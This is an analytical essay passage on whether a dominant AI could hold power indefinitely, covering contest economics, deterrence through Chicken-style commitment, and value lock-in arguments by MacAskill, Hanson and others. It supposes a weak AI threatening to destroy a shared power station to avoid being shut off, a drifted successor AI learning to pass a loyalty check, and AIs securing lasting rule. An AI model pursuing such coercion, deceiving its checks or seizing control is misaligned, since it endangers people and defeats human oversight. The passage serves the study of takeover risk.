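Kuang and Lu (2026) study contests made up of several Tullock battles, in which the cost of effort in one battle can depend on effort in the others. Suppose an AI with a tenfold advantage doubles its holdings, and this doubles the cost of each unit of defence. Its advantage falls to fivefold, and its spending rises from 8.3% of the original prize to 14% of a prize twice as large, which is 28% of the original. An AI that foresaw this might decline to expand. The cost of defence would then limit it through diminishing returns, however weak its rivals were.

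### Cheap attacks and stubborn rivals

A weak rival may still attack efficiently, as the program that beat KataGo did. A contest depends on how efficiently each side attacks or defends, which need not follow general ability. If a rival far behind in everything else can attack as efficiently as the holder can defend, the holder spends 25% of the prize's value, as it would against an equal, and wins only half the time.

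This would undermine the argument more than larger holdings would, because a holder would have to improve its defences faster than its rivals improved their attacks, and getting better at other things wouldn't be enough. Recent language models have become much harder to attack, but the Go results suggest that attackers may keep finding new flaws.

A rival can also make up for weakness by valuing the prize more. If it is a tenth as efficient as the holder but values the prize ten times as highly, the holder again spends 25% of what the prize is worth to the holder. A wide gap in capability might even produce such rivals, because a holder that took nearly everything would leave them with little to live on. They would then have a strong reason to fight for what remained, which would hardly matter to the holder.

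Other rivals win by refusing to back down. One of the replies to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who can visibly commit to going straight beats a clever opponent, whose best response is to swerve. The reply also mentions Cold War arguments for putting weapons on automatic alert, to keep the threat of retaliation credible even when retaliating no longer served any purpose.

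A weak AI with a credible way to do damage could use the same method against a dominant one. It might, for example, arrange for a program to destroy a shared power station if anyone cut off the weak AI's power. The dominant AI could try to disarm the rival first, or commit to never giving in. Both would be easier for a more capable AI, but once the rival's commitment is in place and visible, intelligence doesn't improve the choice between giving in and letting the damage happen. The dominant AI would have to settle for less, and its upkeep might appear low because it had avoided the fight.

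### When no rivals are left

If a dominant AI could reach and keep a position without rivals, the argument about matched rivals would no longer apply, because the AI would not have to use more resources than a competitor. It would only need to keep its own system in order and prevent new rivals from appearing.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could keep institutions stable for very long periods. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form has greatly shrunk. A locked-in feature can still change, as when a society is locked into a cycle.

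In Forethought's summary of the mechanism, one dominant power, which could be a state, a company or an alliance, wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, either by putting the AGI in charge or by building every military and police system to obey it. These systems also watch for anyone trying to build an AI that is not loyal to the constitution.

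The power stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. Finally, AGIs that keep learning might slowly change their goals, so the power periodically loads the original AGI and has it check whether its successors still follow the constitution. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution meant, instead of leaving that to later judges.

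Human regimes have no equivalent of these steps. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and nobody can ask the founders. MacAskill adds that a regime able to design its future citizens could make them content with its rule, and would then no longer need to watch them. If the design worked on everyone, it would remove most of the surveillance work that the Stasi had to do.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure power for only ten years, but use those years to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk per year keeps falling. Suppose the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. They would have a 60% chance of still being in power after ten periods, or 10,230 years. If they instead faced a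 5% risk every ten years, their chance of lasting that long would be practically zero.

Even if each period is longer than the last, a constant 5% risk of losing power in each would eventually end a dominant AI's rule. To rule indefinitely, it would also need the risk per period to shrink. If the risk halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 90%. Whether a dominant AI could reduce its risks that quickly is the hard question, and nobody has any experience of it.

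In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), Robin Hanson objects to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He argues that an AI that can't die could still face competition. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Immortality doesn't keep values fixed either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but it "rots", becoming harder to use and maintain as the things around it change.

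The stored original is only a partial answer to drifting values. It has to understand its successors to compare their goals with its own, and after centuries of progress they might be far more capable than it is. A successor whose values had drifted could have learned to pass the check. If the power upgraded the original to keep up, the upgrade might itself introduce drift. Extra copies of the original wouldn't help, since they would share any mistake in it.

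Hanson's other main objection is that the argument needs one power to take over first. The only route he finds remotely adequate is a very sudden leap in one AI's abilities, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies on a broader claim, that fast growth would probably put one country or coalition far ahead. The essay also allows for stability without a single winner. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could each hold what they had indefinitely and at low cost. Past periods in which defence had the advantage ended when somebody invented a better attack, so this kind of stability also depends on invention ending.

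Holden Karnofsky used lock-in in his case for the importance of this century, but called it a weak point in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was supported only by some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since described the mechanism in far more detail, but its central steps still depend on technology that doesn't exist, above all a reliable way to give an AI a lasting goal and verify it.

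Hanson thinks that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. That would hardly affect a holder in the meantime, but the lack of rivals creates a nearer danger. Gilpin describes dominant peoples who came to see their position as the natural order, and who neither made concessions to challengers nor paid for an adequate defence. An AI might not grow complacent in that way, but after centuries without a serious challenge it would have little evidence of whether its defences still worked, unless it kept spending resources on test attacks.
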